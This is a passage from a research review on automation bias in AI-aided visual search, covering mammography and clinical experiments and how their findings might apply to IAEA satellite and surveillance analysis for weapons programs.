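Kahn and colleagues emphasise the 3.9% and 9.0%, but those percentages appear to include the rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this error. The bottom row better measures how often wrong advice misled people, and its percentages are about twice as high. Even that row seems to include people whose first answer was already wrong and who had no correct answer to abandon.

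The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. If the advice was correct in only half the rounds, rejecting it in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting about nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably counts people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so it is a poor measure of distrust of AI.

The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, even after adjustment for practice scores and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. Skill at the task may also contribute. The public got 52% of the practice answers right, barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. A score from five practice rounds is too crude to adjust fully for differences in skill. The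 cadets were also volunteers from a single course, and they took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The matched public sample made almost no distinction between the two.

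Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could detect only commission errors. When participants received no recommendation from the AI, they had no opportunity to revise their answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of one would have changed it. Participants also could not overlook a target, since every round displayed an aircraft and asked what it was.

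## Which ways of presenting the algorithm's output reduce missed targets?

People miss fewer targets outside the aid's marks if they search the image before the marks appear. A strong warning that marks can be wrong also reduced these misses when targets were common. Neither measure clearly helped people find targets on images with no marks. The table compares experiments in which students with no medical training looked for cancers pasted into real mammograms.

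| Change in presentation | Misses when the aid was right | Misses when its mark was elsewhere | Misses when it gave no mark or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks after a first decision, not at once | More | Fewer | No clear change |
| Marks only on request, not at once | More | No clear change | No clear change |
| Strong warning, common cancers | No clear change | Fewer | No clear change |
| Strong warning, rare cancers | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
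| Messages only as warnings, not on every image | Unclear | – | Fewer |

The groups were small, so "no clear change" could hide a moderate effect.

### Searching first and seeing the marks afterwards

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested the first two changes. Each student read 1,000 mammograms in each of two sessions, and 10% contained a cancer. The aid made errors at the same rates as in Kunar and colleagues' 2017 experiments, so in each session it put a box in the wrong place for 20 of the 100 cancers and showed no box for another 20.

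In one experiment, 20 students judged whether each image showed cancer, saw it again with any box the computer aid had drawn, and then confirmed or changed their answer. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Nearly all of the clear improvement came from images where the aid had drawn a box in the wrong place.

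The students do not seem to have searched those images again, because their second answers took about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first. Kunar suggests that a box on an image they had just cleared made them think they had overlooked something. They reported only whether a cancer was present, not where, so a student who changed an answer because of a box on healthy tissue was marked correct if there was a cancer elsewhere in the image. Changing answers for this reason should also have produced more false alarms, so it may not be the whole explanation. No group looked twice without an aid, so the results don't show how much a second look achieves by itself.

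Students missed more of the correctly boxed cancers when the boxes appeared later (11%) than when they appeared immediately (6%), perhaps because people are reluctant to abandon a decision they have just made. Radiologists using older CAD also dismissed many correct marks.

This drawback matters more as the aid improves. If the gains and losses in Kunar's experiment stayed the same, immediate marks would reduce total misses once an aid correctly marked roughly 75% to 85% of cancers. The threshold depends on whether her averages give equal weight to each kind of image. Du-Crow and colleagues also found in 2019 that readers who knew marks were coming looked at less of the image in their first search than readers with no aid.

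In Kunar's other experiment, students could choose after each answer whether to consult the aid. They did so for only 34% of the images, and hardly more often when there was a cancer than when there was none. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when boxes appeared automatically, though their false-alarm rate was lower (17% against 30%). People who have overlooked a cancer usually don't know they need help, which limits the usefulness of an aid they have to request.

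Earlier research was more favourable to showing the algorithm's output only on request. Hupse and colleagues reported in 2013 that radiologists found masses better when they could query a suspicious place than when marks appeared automatically, but cancers were common in their test set. PRAIM's safety net appeared without the radiologist requesting it.

### Warnings of a cancer, and messages that there is none

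Some aids assess the whole image without marking a location. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested four versions of such an aid on 152 students, each of whom saw only one. Of the 300 mammograms, 30 contained a cancer. The aid gave a warning for 20 of those and for 90 of the 270 healthy images.

Two versions of the aid displayed only warnings, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two also labelled every remaining image, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Students missed fewer cancers overall when the aid displayed only warnings, and their miss rate differed less between cancers with and without a warning. False alarms did not differ significantly.

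A blank space and the words "Cancer Absent" carried the same information, because both appeared on exactly the images for which the aid had no warning. The words apparently reassured people more than the blank space did. This comparison is the best evidence that changing the display can reduce misses on images where the aid failed to flag a target.

Displaying only warnings, with the wording "Cancer Present", produced the fewest misses of the four versions, and Patterson and Kunar recommend testing it in clinics. The case for definite wording is weaker than the case for displaying only warnings, because wording had no significant effect on misses overall and definite messages widened the gap in misses between cancers with and without a warning. The "Cancer Likely" group also missed more of the cancers with a warning than of those without one, which the researchers could not explain.

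### Marks that show the strength of the evidence

An ordinary mark looks the same whether the software is almost certain or only just over its threshold. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) tested marks that show how strong the evidence is. People looked at six patches of coloured dots, chose the one most likely to be a target and rated their confidence. A simulated aid either ringed only the patches above its threshold or ringed every patch, using a stronger colour for stronger evidence.

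Graded marks gave a modestly larger area under the ROC curve than yes-or-no marks in all three experiments, each with 12 to 15 people. In the experiment that included targets at 10% prevalence, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, whichever kind of mark they saw. In another experiment, grading only the marks above the threshold worked about as well as grading all six marks, which would make graded marks easier to use on a mammogram.

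These results don't show whether graded marks reduce misses when the aid is wrong, because the analysis did not separate those cases. The aid's evidence was also independent of the colours people saw. Mammography software tends to miss the same cancers as radiologists, so a radiologist would gain less.

Other experiments found no benefit from showing how strong an aid's evidence was. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did not use their aid any better when they saw this information, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same for people managing uncrewed vehicles. Showing the strength of the evidence may help more when people can use it to choose which of several places to check first than when it accompanies a single recommendation.

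### Do people search better if they know the aid makes mistakes?

In 2023, Kunar and Watson tested whether telling people about an aid's weaknesses would make them search more carefully. In their first experiment, 20 students read that the aid greatly helped people find cancers, and another 20 read that it was likely to make them miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly. Half of the mammograms contained a mass. The two groups performed about equally well.

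The second experiment used much stronger instructions. One group read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored, while the other read that the boxes were accurate and should be used. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms at false marks. It did not miss significantly more of the correctly boxed cancers.

When Kunar and Watson repeated this with cancers in only 10% of the images, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer clearly reduced misses. The warning may also be less effective than it looks in this comparison, because no group read neutral instructions and some of the difference could come from telling the other students to trust the aid. Even students told to ignore the boxes still followed them to some extent.

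A service that has bought an aid is unlikely to tell its staff to ignore it, but it could tell them what mistakes the aid usually makes. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested this with a simulated target recogniser, and found that knowing which way the aid tended to err changed people's willingness to report a target but not their ability to tell targets from non-targets. In Matzen's experiments, too, a specific warning about missed targets did not reliably help people find them.

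### When the aid withholds its advice

Another approach, called selective prediction, is to withhold advice that is likely to do harm and tell the person to decide alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 US clinicians, who read case notes and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they decided whether to treat each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which could occur in any combination.

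Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of 28 of the study's 135 scores. The researchers chose those 28 because they knew about 90% of them were wrong, not because the AI was unsure. The table covers only the decisions to which those 28 scores applied.

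| | No AI | All scores shown | Mostly wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians left a disease untreated about as often when they saw no score as when they saw scores that usually made the disease look wrongly unlikely.

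Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a withheld score to mean that the AI had not found the disease. If so, the instructions did not prevent this, even though clinicians had to confirm before continuing that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other diseases. The study did not test either explanation.

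The false-negative rate rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools at work, compared with 13 among those who had not. The clinicians who had used them may have understood deferral better, but they were also older and more likely to be physicians. The researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or haste could have contributed to the rise in false negatives in both groups. The randomized comparison between the two groups with AI gives good reason to doubt that withholding wrong scores prevents undertreatment, but it is weaker evidence that withholding them caused undertreatment. A real system would probably do worse, because there would be no way to tell in advance which predictions were wrong. It could withhold low-confidence predictions, but it would still show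 wrong predictions made with high confidence.

Deferral worked better in Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. In an online study, 198 people looked for animals in 80 difficult photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They were right 58.4% of the time with no information from the AI and 61.9% when told only that it had deferred to them. Seeing the AI's guess lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the guess was wrong and raised it by 5.1 when the guess was right.

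Bondi and colleagues think that people concentrated harder because a deferral implied that the image was difficult. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, yet they left more disease untreated than they had without AI. Unlike Bondi's participants, they saw the AI's scores for some diseases beside gaps where it had deferred on others, and a gap in a list of findings looks more like a negative result than having no list at all. Hiding all the advice on a case might therefore be safer than hiding part of it, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

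### Would these effects last in professional use?

Most of these experiments measured what untrained people did in their first few hours with an aid, but radiologists' responses to an aid change over a much longer period. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US hospital system that had installed software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The share of the software's positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, then levelled off. They disagreed with only 2% to 3% of its negative findings throughout.

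The radiologists may have learned that the positive findings were usually right, or they may have checked them less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell which, and the software's interface also improved during those years. Either way, a display that works well when people are sceptical of an aid may work differently a year later. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others rejected almost none. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study of chest X-rays, also found signs that radiologists differed in how much they relied on the software's boxes.

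The effect of warnings seems the least likely to last. The students read theirs just before a single session, while a radiologist would have to remember one through months in which most of the software's advice proved correct. The order of reading is easier to maintain if the software hides its marks until the radiologist has recorded a decision, as in AI-STREAM, though the software can't ensure that the first search is careful.

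The students may also have missed cancers for different reasons than professionals did. Kunar chose cancers that were easy to recognise once a person looked at them, and her students answered in a second or two. In the experiment with marks on request, she discarded 14% of the answers, nearly all because they took less than a fifth of a second. Many of the professionals in earlier studies seem to have looked at an unmarked cancer and judged it harmless. Delaying the marks could help them, because they would judge the suspicious area before knowing that the software had not marked it. However, the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment often revised a judgement after receiving wrong advice, so the delay would help only if they kept to their first decision.

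A rule against cancelling a recall because the software marked nothing would protect the reader's decision to recall. Reading services could test this rule, or a display that gives only warnings, by adding known targets that the software leaves unmarked to the normal workload and counting how many their staff find over a year. Airports already add test targets by projecting images of threats into baggage scans.

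## How far do these findings apply to searching for signs of weapons programs?

The general patterns of aided search probably apply to searches for signs of nuclear weapons programs, but the measured effect sizes do not. The closest direct evidence is a small experiment with photographs of cooling towers. For chemical and biological weapons programs, findings about how people use an aid's output matter more than findings about how they search.

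### What inspectors and analysts look for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, work known as safeguards. In 2024, it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. *When Does Seeing Become Believing* (Matzen, 2022) lists the aims of safeguards as detecting states that divert nuclear material, misuse known facilities or build unknown ones.

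Cameras record what happens at a facility between inspections. Inspectors later search the images for events such as the movement of a spent fuel cask, and check that the operator has used the material as declared. Only a very small fraction of the images show anything relevant, according to *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* (2015). Most relevant events are legitimate, so inspectors see real targets fairly regularly even if they never see a diversion.

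Unknown facilities are a different problem. Analysts look for them in satellite images and in open sources such as scientific papers, trade records, news and social media. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017. The 2023 total is about nine images per state, which suggests that analysts mostly study chosen places rather than sweep whole countries. They often compare two images of the same place to see what has changed.

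### What AI does in this work

In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised deep-learning software to analyse surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), who work at the agency, describe such a system in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*. They trained neural networks to spot casks moving from cooling ponds to dry storage at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. The software flags these movements and can fill in part of a report. An inspector then interprets the flagged events.

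Inspectors had a software aid long before deep learning. They normally use motion detection, which flags changes in a chosen part of the picture and so raises many false alarms, much as older CAD did. Thomas and colleagues found the networks far more accurate than motion detection. The networks also change which images inspectors look at closely.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has developed a similar tool, which inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear authority, are now introducing across the EU. It can cut the events for close manual review from 700 to 11 over six months, according to the Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026). Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026) that each camera and area of interest gets its own model because facilities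 differ so much in what they contain and what happens there. Inspectors train these models themselves by labelling examples.

Suppose 10 of the 700 events were relevant. On the old list, 1.4% of events would be relevant, and an inspector might well miss one through boredom or haste. If all ten are among the 11 events on the new list, 91% of the listed events are relevant, and the low-prevalence effect should almost disappear. But if the software leaves one of the ten off the list, the gain is lost, because the inspector may never look at that event. The Joint Research Centre states that the tool still spots everything that matters, but it doesn't give a miss rate.

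Use of AI for satellite images seems less advanced. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the report of a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, proposed that the agency build its own benchmarks for satellite image analysis so that it could test models under safeguards conditions before relying on them. AI was already helping to find and rank open-source information and to review surveillance footage. The report ruled out using AI to replace analysts or to recommend conclusions about a state.

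### Finding cooling towers in photographs

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, who also ran the experiments with Ts and Ls, tested a simulated aid on a task closer to safeguards (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*). People looked at photographs one at a time and decided whether each contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide concrete kind with a narrow waist. Other photographs showed windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam with no visible source. One version of the task had no aid. In the other, an aid that was right 80% of the time drew a box around anything it classed as a cooling tower.

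Most participants were online workers, whom Gastelum and colleagues call novices. The researchers also recruited a few nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia's staff.

| Accuracy compared with no aid | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | Better | Better, especially when it marked a tower |
| False mark on another structure | No worse | Worse |
| Tower left unmarked | No worse | Worse |

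False marks seem to have been a serious problem for the novices. In *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) reported that the aid lowered accuracy on photographs without a tower. Most of those photographs presumably had no box, so the false marks must have done more harm than any good the aid did by correctly leaving the other photographs unmarked. In *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues reported that novices also relied on the aid more than experts did for the hardest photographs. This fits the findings from mammography and brain scans, where false advice misled less experienced readers more easily.

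The evidence for experts is much weaker. Gastelum and colleagues call it a small case study with "a small number" of experts, too few to rule out a moderate loss. There is also reason to suspect a loss. The experts did better on photographs without a tower when the aid correctly drew no box, so they apparently took the lack of a box as evidence that there was no tower. People who do that should miss a few more of the towers that the aid fails to mark, unless those towers are obvious to them.

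The cooling towers may well have been obvious to a fuel-cycle expert. The 2021 presentation describes them as harder to identify than Ts and Ls, and possibly subjective, but an expert knows their shape, and the images were ordinary photographs of real structures. An undeclared facility seen from above may have no feature this recognizable. A cooling tower is also weak evidence of a weapons program, since coal-fired power stations have them too. A short experiment also cannot reproduce the months in which an analyst finds nothing.

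### How the work differs from screening

The next table compares the search for weapons programs with breast and baggage screening, and shows how each difference would probably affect errors caused by the aid.

| | Breast and baggage screening | Search for weapons programs | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1 in 200 mammograms, about 7 guns per million passengers | Very few known cases | More likely | Less likely |
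| Definition of the target | Fairly clear, with many examples | Clear for a fuel cask, vague for an unknown plant | More likely when vague | More likely when vague |
| Learning the truth | Minutes to years | Years, or never | Persist longer | Persist longer |
| Concealment | None for cancers, common for weapons | Likely | Somewhat more likely | More likely if images are faked |
| Unmarked images | Usually seen by a person | Often seen by nobody | More likely | No effect |
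| Following up a mark | A recall or a bag search | Cheap at first, then very costly | More likely if analysts become strict early | Less likely |
| Review by colleagues | One or two other people | A team with several kinds of evidence | Less likely if other evidence exists | Less likely |

The effect of prevalence depends on how the search begins. An analyst who sweeps a large area will see almost nothing but harmless land, and should become stricter and quicker to move on. But Parada and colleagues point out that some investigations of undeclared nuclear activities began with information from third parties. An analyst checking a tip about a particular building may have an even chance of finding something. That analyst should be more inclined to see a target in weak evidence, and a mark on the building could make a commission error more likely.

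Vague targets make it harder to check the aid's marks, as mammogram readers found with harmless masses. An analyst can immediately dismiss a box the aid draws around a windmill, but not one around an unfamiliar industrial building. If the aid doesn't mark the building, the analyst may take that as a reason to dismiss it. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* therefore recommends testing aids in the setting where they will be used, especially when the target is vague.

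Analysts may wait a very long time to learn whether they were right. The IAEA's 2025 report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* shows that the agency was still assessing the possible presence of undeclared nuclear material in Iran in connection with past activities. In January 2026, the agency told Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (IAEA, 2026). Analysts in this position can't easily learn how often an aid is wrong, but the lack of feedback may at least make their criterion shift less, as it did in the laboratory.

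Concealment makes every method of detection less effective. If a hidden site would have fooled an unaided analyst too, the aid's failure to flag it does no harm. The danger is greatest when the analyst would have noticed something odd that the software had not been trained to recognise. Parada and colleagues also warn that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide their own activities or to incriminate another state. Altered pictures are an old problem, and they cite a Swedish agency that covered a government headquarters with fake trees and fields on published aerial photographs.

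A false alarm does more harm later in a case. Early on, an analyst can order another image or look up trade records without troubling anyone, so it makes sense to follow up weak evidence. Asking a state for access to a site takes far stronger evidence, and a false accusation would damage trust in the inspectors. An analyst who is already thinking about the accusation when looking at the first image may demand strong evidence too soon and drop a real site that another image would have confirmed.

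Review by colleagues mostly protects against commission errors. At the IAEA, a group of specialists evaluates all the relevant information about a state, and open-source analysts validate what they collect before others use it. A colleague can reject a false mark that an analyst has accepted, but nobody brings the group a satellite tile in which the aid marked nothing and the analyst saw nothing. The group can make up for such a miss only if another source, such as a trade record or an environmental sample, points to the same place.

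### Buildings with legitimate uses

Some nuclear sites have features that would be hard to explain if the site were not nuclear, and a detector can learn those features if it has enough examples. Chemical and biological weapons programs have fewer such features. A pesticide factory and a chemical weapons factory may look much alike from above, and a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes may be developing vaccines. These buildings are often easy to find because they appear on public maps, but it is hard to work out what people do inside them, and an overhead image may not show this at all.

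A wrong mark on such a building is more like a wrong diagnosis than a false mark on a mammogram, because the analyst can look at the building for as long as they like and still have no way to reject the aid's suggestion. The best comparisons are therefore with experiments on advice about an object already in view, such as Dratsch's test of BI-RADS categories and the West Point study of aircraft. In another Sandia study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) concluded that correct automated suggestions can improve people's decisions about whether documents contain classified information, and that incorrect ones may impair them.

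Omission errors can still occur. If a program ranks hundreds of known factories by how suspicious they are, an analyst may never open the file on one near the bottom. To avoid that, the analyst needs other information, such as what the factory buys and who works there, rather than better visual search. There seems to be no experiment on chemical or biological sites comparable to the one on cooling towers, so any claim about aids for finding them rests on analogy.

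### Twenty sites in 100,000 tiles

Suppose an agency divides a region into 100,000 image tiles, 20 of which each contain an undeclared site. It searches them with a good detection aid, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Tiles with a site | Tiles without a site | Chance that a tile has a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 18 | About 1,000 | 1 in 57 |
| Unmarked | 2 | About 98,980 | 1 in 49,500 |
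| All tiles | 20 | 99,980 | 1 in 5,000 |

If an analyst spends five minutes on each marked tile, the whole list takes about 85 hours, or less than five hours per real site. Searching the unmarked tiles at one minute each would take about 1,650 hours, most of a working year. Even an analyst who overlooked nothing would spend an average of 825 hours finding each of the two remaining sites. An agency would therefore understandably leave those tiles unsearched, and a person told to search them would soon lose concentration.

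People can also make mistakes on the tiles that the aid marks. Suppose the analyst accepts 15 of the 18 real sites and 50 of the 1,000 harmless places. A colleague then reviews those 65 candidates and rejects one real site and 45 harmless places, leaving 14 real sites and 5 harmless places. Of the six real sites lost, the aid missed two and people rejected four that it had marked.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting aids for safeguards to miss fewer targets, even if they make more false marks. They expect analysts who are unsure about a false mark to consult a colleague, who can help them dismiss it. The example gives some support to this advice. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 95% and reduced specificity to 95%, the aid would mark one more real site and 4,000 more harmless places. Checking those would take about 333 hours, less than half the time needed to find a site among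 the unmarked tiles.

But the extra site is a small gain, and it disappears if the longer list causes people to dismiss one more real site. Colleagues can make that mistake too, as the arbitrating pairs in the London screening study did. An agency should therefore measure what its analysts and reviewers do with correct marks before it lowers the threshold.

### Could agencies test analysts with planted images?

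An agency could add images of known weapons sites to an analyst's normal work, as airports add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of bags that screeners inspect. This would show how many of the planted sites analysts find and how many of the software's correct marks they dismiss. Planted images of harmless sites would show how often analysts accept the software's false marks.

A better design would also measure the harm done when the aid fails to mark a site. For each planted site, the agency could choose at random whether the aid marks it, leaves it unmarked or is switched off. The difference in detection rates between the last two conditions would measure that harm, which most studies of radiologists could not isolate. With 50 tests of each kind and detection rates near 80%, the margin of error on that difference would be about 16 percentage points, small enough to reveal a very large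 loss but not a moderate one. Scores for individual analysts would be even less reliable, as they are for airport screeners.

Planted tests are most practical for surveillance footage because agencies have recordings of real cask movements, and the events look much the same each time. IAEA inspectors have already tried an earlier review program on a benchmark set of image reviews, with promising results. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues captured images representative of safeguards work during a training exercise, and similar exercises could supply staged events for tests.

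Realistic satellite images of secret sites are much harder to obtain. Parada and colleagues give several reasons: there have been few cases, the images may be sensitive, and a state can pursue a weapon in many ways. Experts must also spend a lot of time labeling the images. Computer-generated images help with standard objects. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* reports that Sandia created a set of synthetic and real images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment, because public examples are rare. The set has more than a million images, but *Using Object Detection to Train Better Image Classifiers* reports that models trained on such images did better on some container designs than on others. Artists can draw containers accurately from their specifications, but searchers have no specifications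 for undiscovered sites.

The shortage of examples also limits tests of the software itself. In *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report that the IAEA's safeguards department has "zero tolerance for false negatives" in some machine-learning tools. No test can prove that a tool meets this standard. If it finds all n of the targets in a test, the true miss rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

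1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test includes 20 targets and the search finds them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is still 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 targets, all of them found. The follow-up to the missile-site search in China kept all 16 known sites, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 17%. Even these limits assume that future targets will resemble the ones in the test.

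Planted satellite images raise a problem that airports don't have. A screener learns within seconds that a projected gun was a test, but an analyst who finds a suspicious site will order more images, search trade records and ask colleagues. These other sources would contain nothing about a planted site, so the test would end once the analyst checked them, unless the agency planted more false evidence. The agency would have to reveal the test before anyone acted on it, and keep careful records so that no planted image entered the real evaluation of a state. Such tests could measure how well analysts spot suspicious sites at first look, but little of how they judge those sites afterwards.

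### The same search in a different job

The main reason to think the findings apply is that people seem to search for different targets in similar ways. Gastelum and colleagues argue that finding a T among Ls uses the same basic mental processes as specialised searches in safeguards. Students, radiologists and airport screeners have shown similar patterns, and nuclear analysts are unlikely to be an exception. The experts' results with cooling towers also resembled the results with letters, in that people could tell a target from a harmless object once they looked at it.

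The novices' results were different, which weakens the argument that findings from any visual search task apply to the search for weapons programs. If the effect of an aid changes so much between searching for letters and searching for cooling towers, it could change again when people search for an unfamiliar building in satellite images.

Analysts also work more slowly than participants in most experiments. A screener clears a bag in a few seconds and never sees it again, whereas an analyst can look at a building again after a week, discuss it with a specialist and check whether the state has imported suitable equipment. Hasty key presses should matter little here, though they could matter when someone clears a long list of marked tiles at a second each.

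An agency may get several chances to find a site, since construction may take years and satellites pass over repeatedly. If software had an independent 10% chance of missing the site in each of three images, it would miss the site in all three only once in 1,000 cases. But software that fails to recognise a certain type of building will probably fail each time, so the true figure could be close to 10%. Looking again therefore helps most when a different person or program does it.

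The findings can be sorted by how much they depend on the details of a task.

| Finding | How safely it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When targets are very rare, most marks are false | Safely | It follows from arithmetic |
| Nobody finds a target in images that software removes from view | Safely, unless other evidence points to it | It does not depend on human behaviour |
| People demand more evidence when targets are rare | Fairly safely for wide searches | It occurs in both novices and professionals |
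| People who can't judge a marked object are more easily misled | Fairly safely | It occurred in medical images and with cooling towers |
| People dismiss correct marks on targets that look harmless | Probably | Radiologists and baggage screeners both do this |
| A missing mark makes people miss more targets | Probably, if a person searches the image | The loss varied widely between tasks |
| Experts are not harmed by an aid's errors | Not safely | The samples were tiny, and some experienced radiologists were harmed |
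| Delayed marks or warnings reduce misses | Not safely | Most of the evidence comes from students in short sessions |
| An aid helps once it marks a certain share of targets | Not as a number | The break-even point depends on the task and the people |

The finding about missing marks is the hardest to apply to weapons searches. An inspector who reviews a flagged list, or an analyst who sees only marked tiles, can miss every unmarked target, whatever their habits. An analyst who examines every part of an image of one suspected site might be affected little by a missing mark, because the tip that led to the image is a reason to keep looking even when the software has marked nothing.
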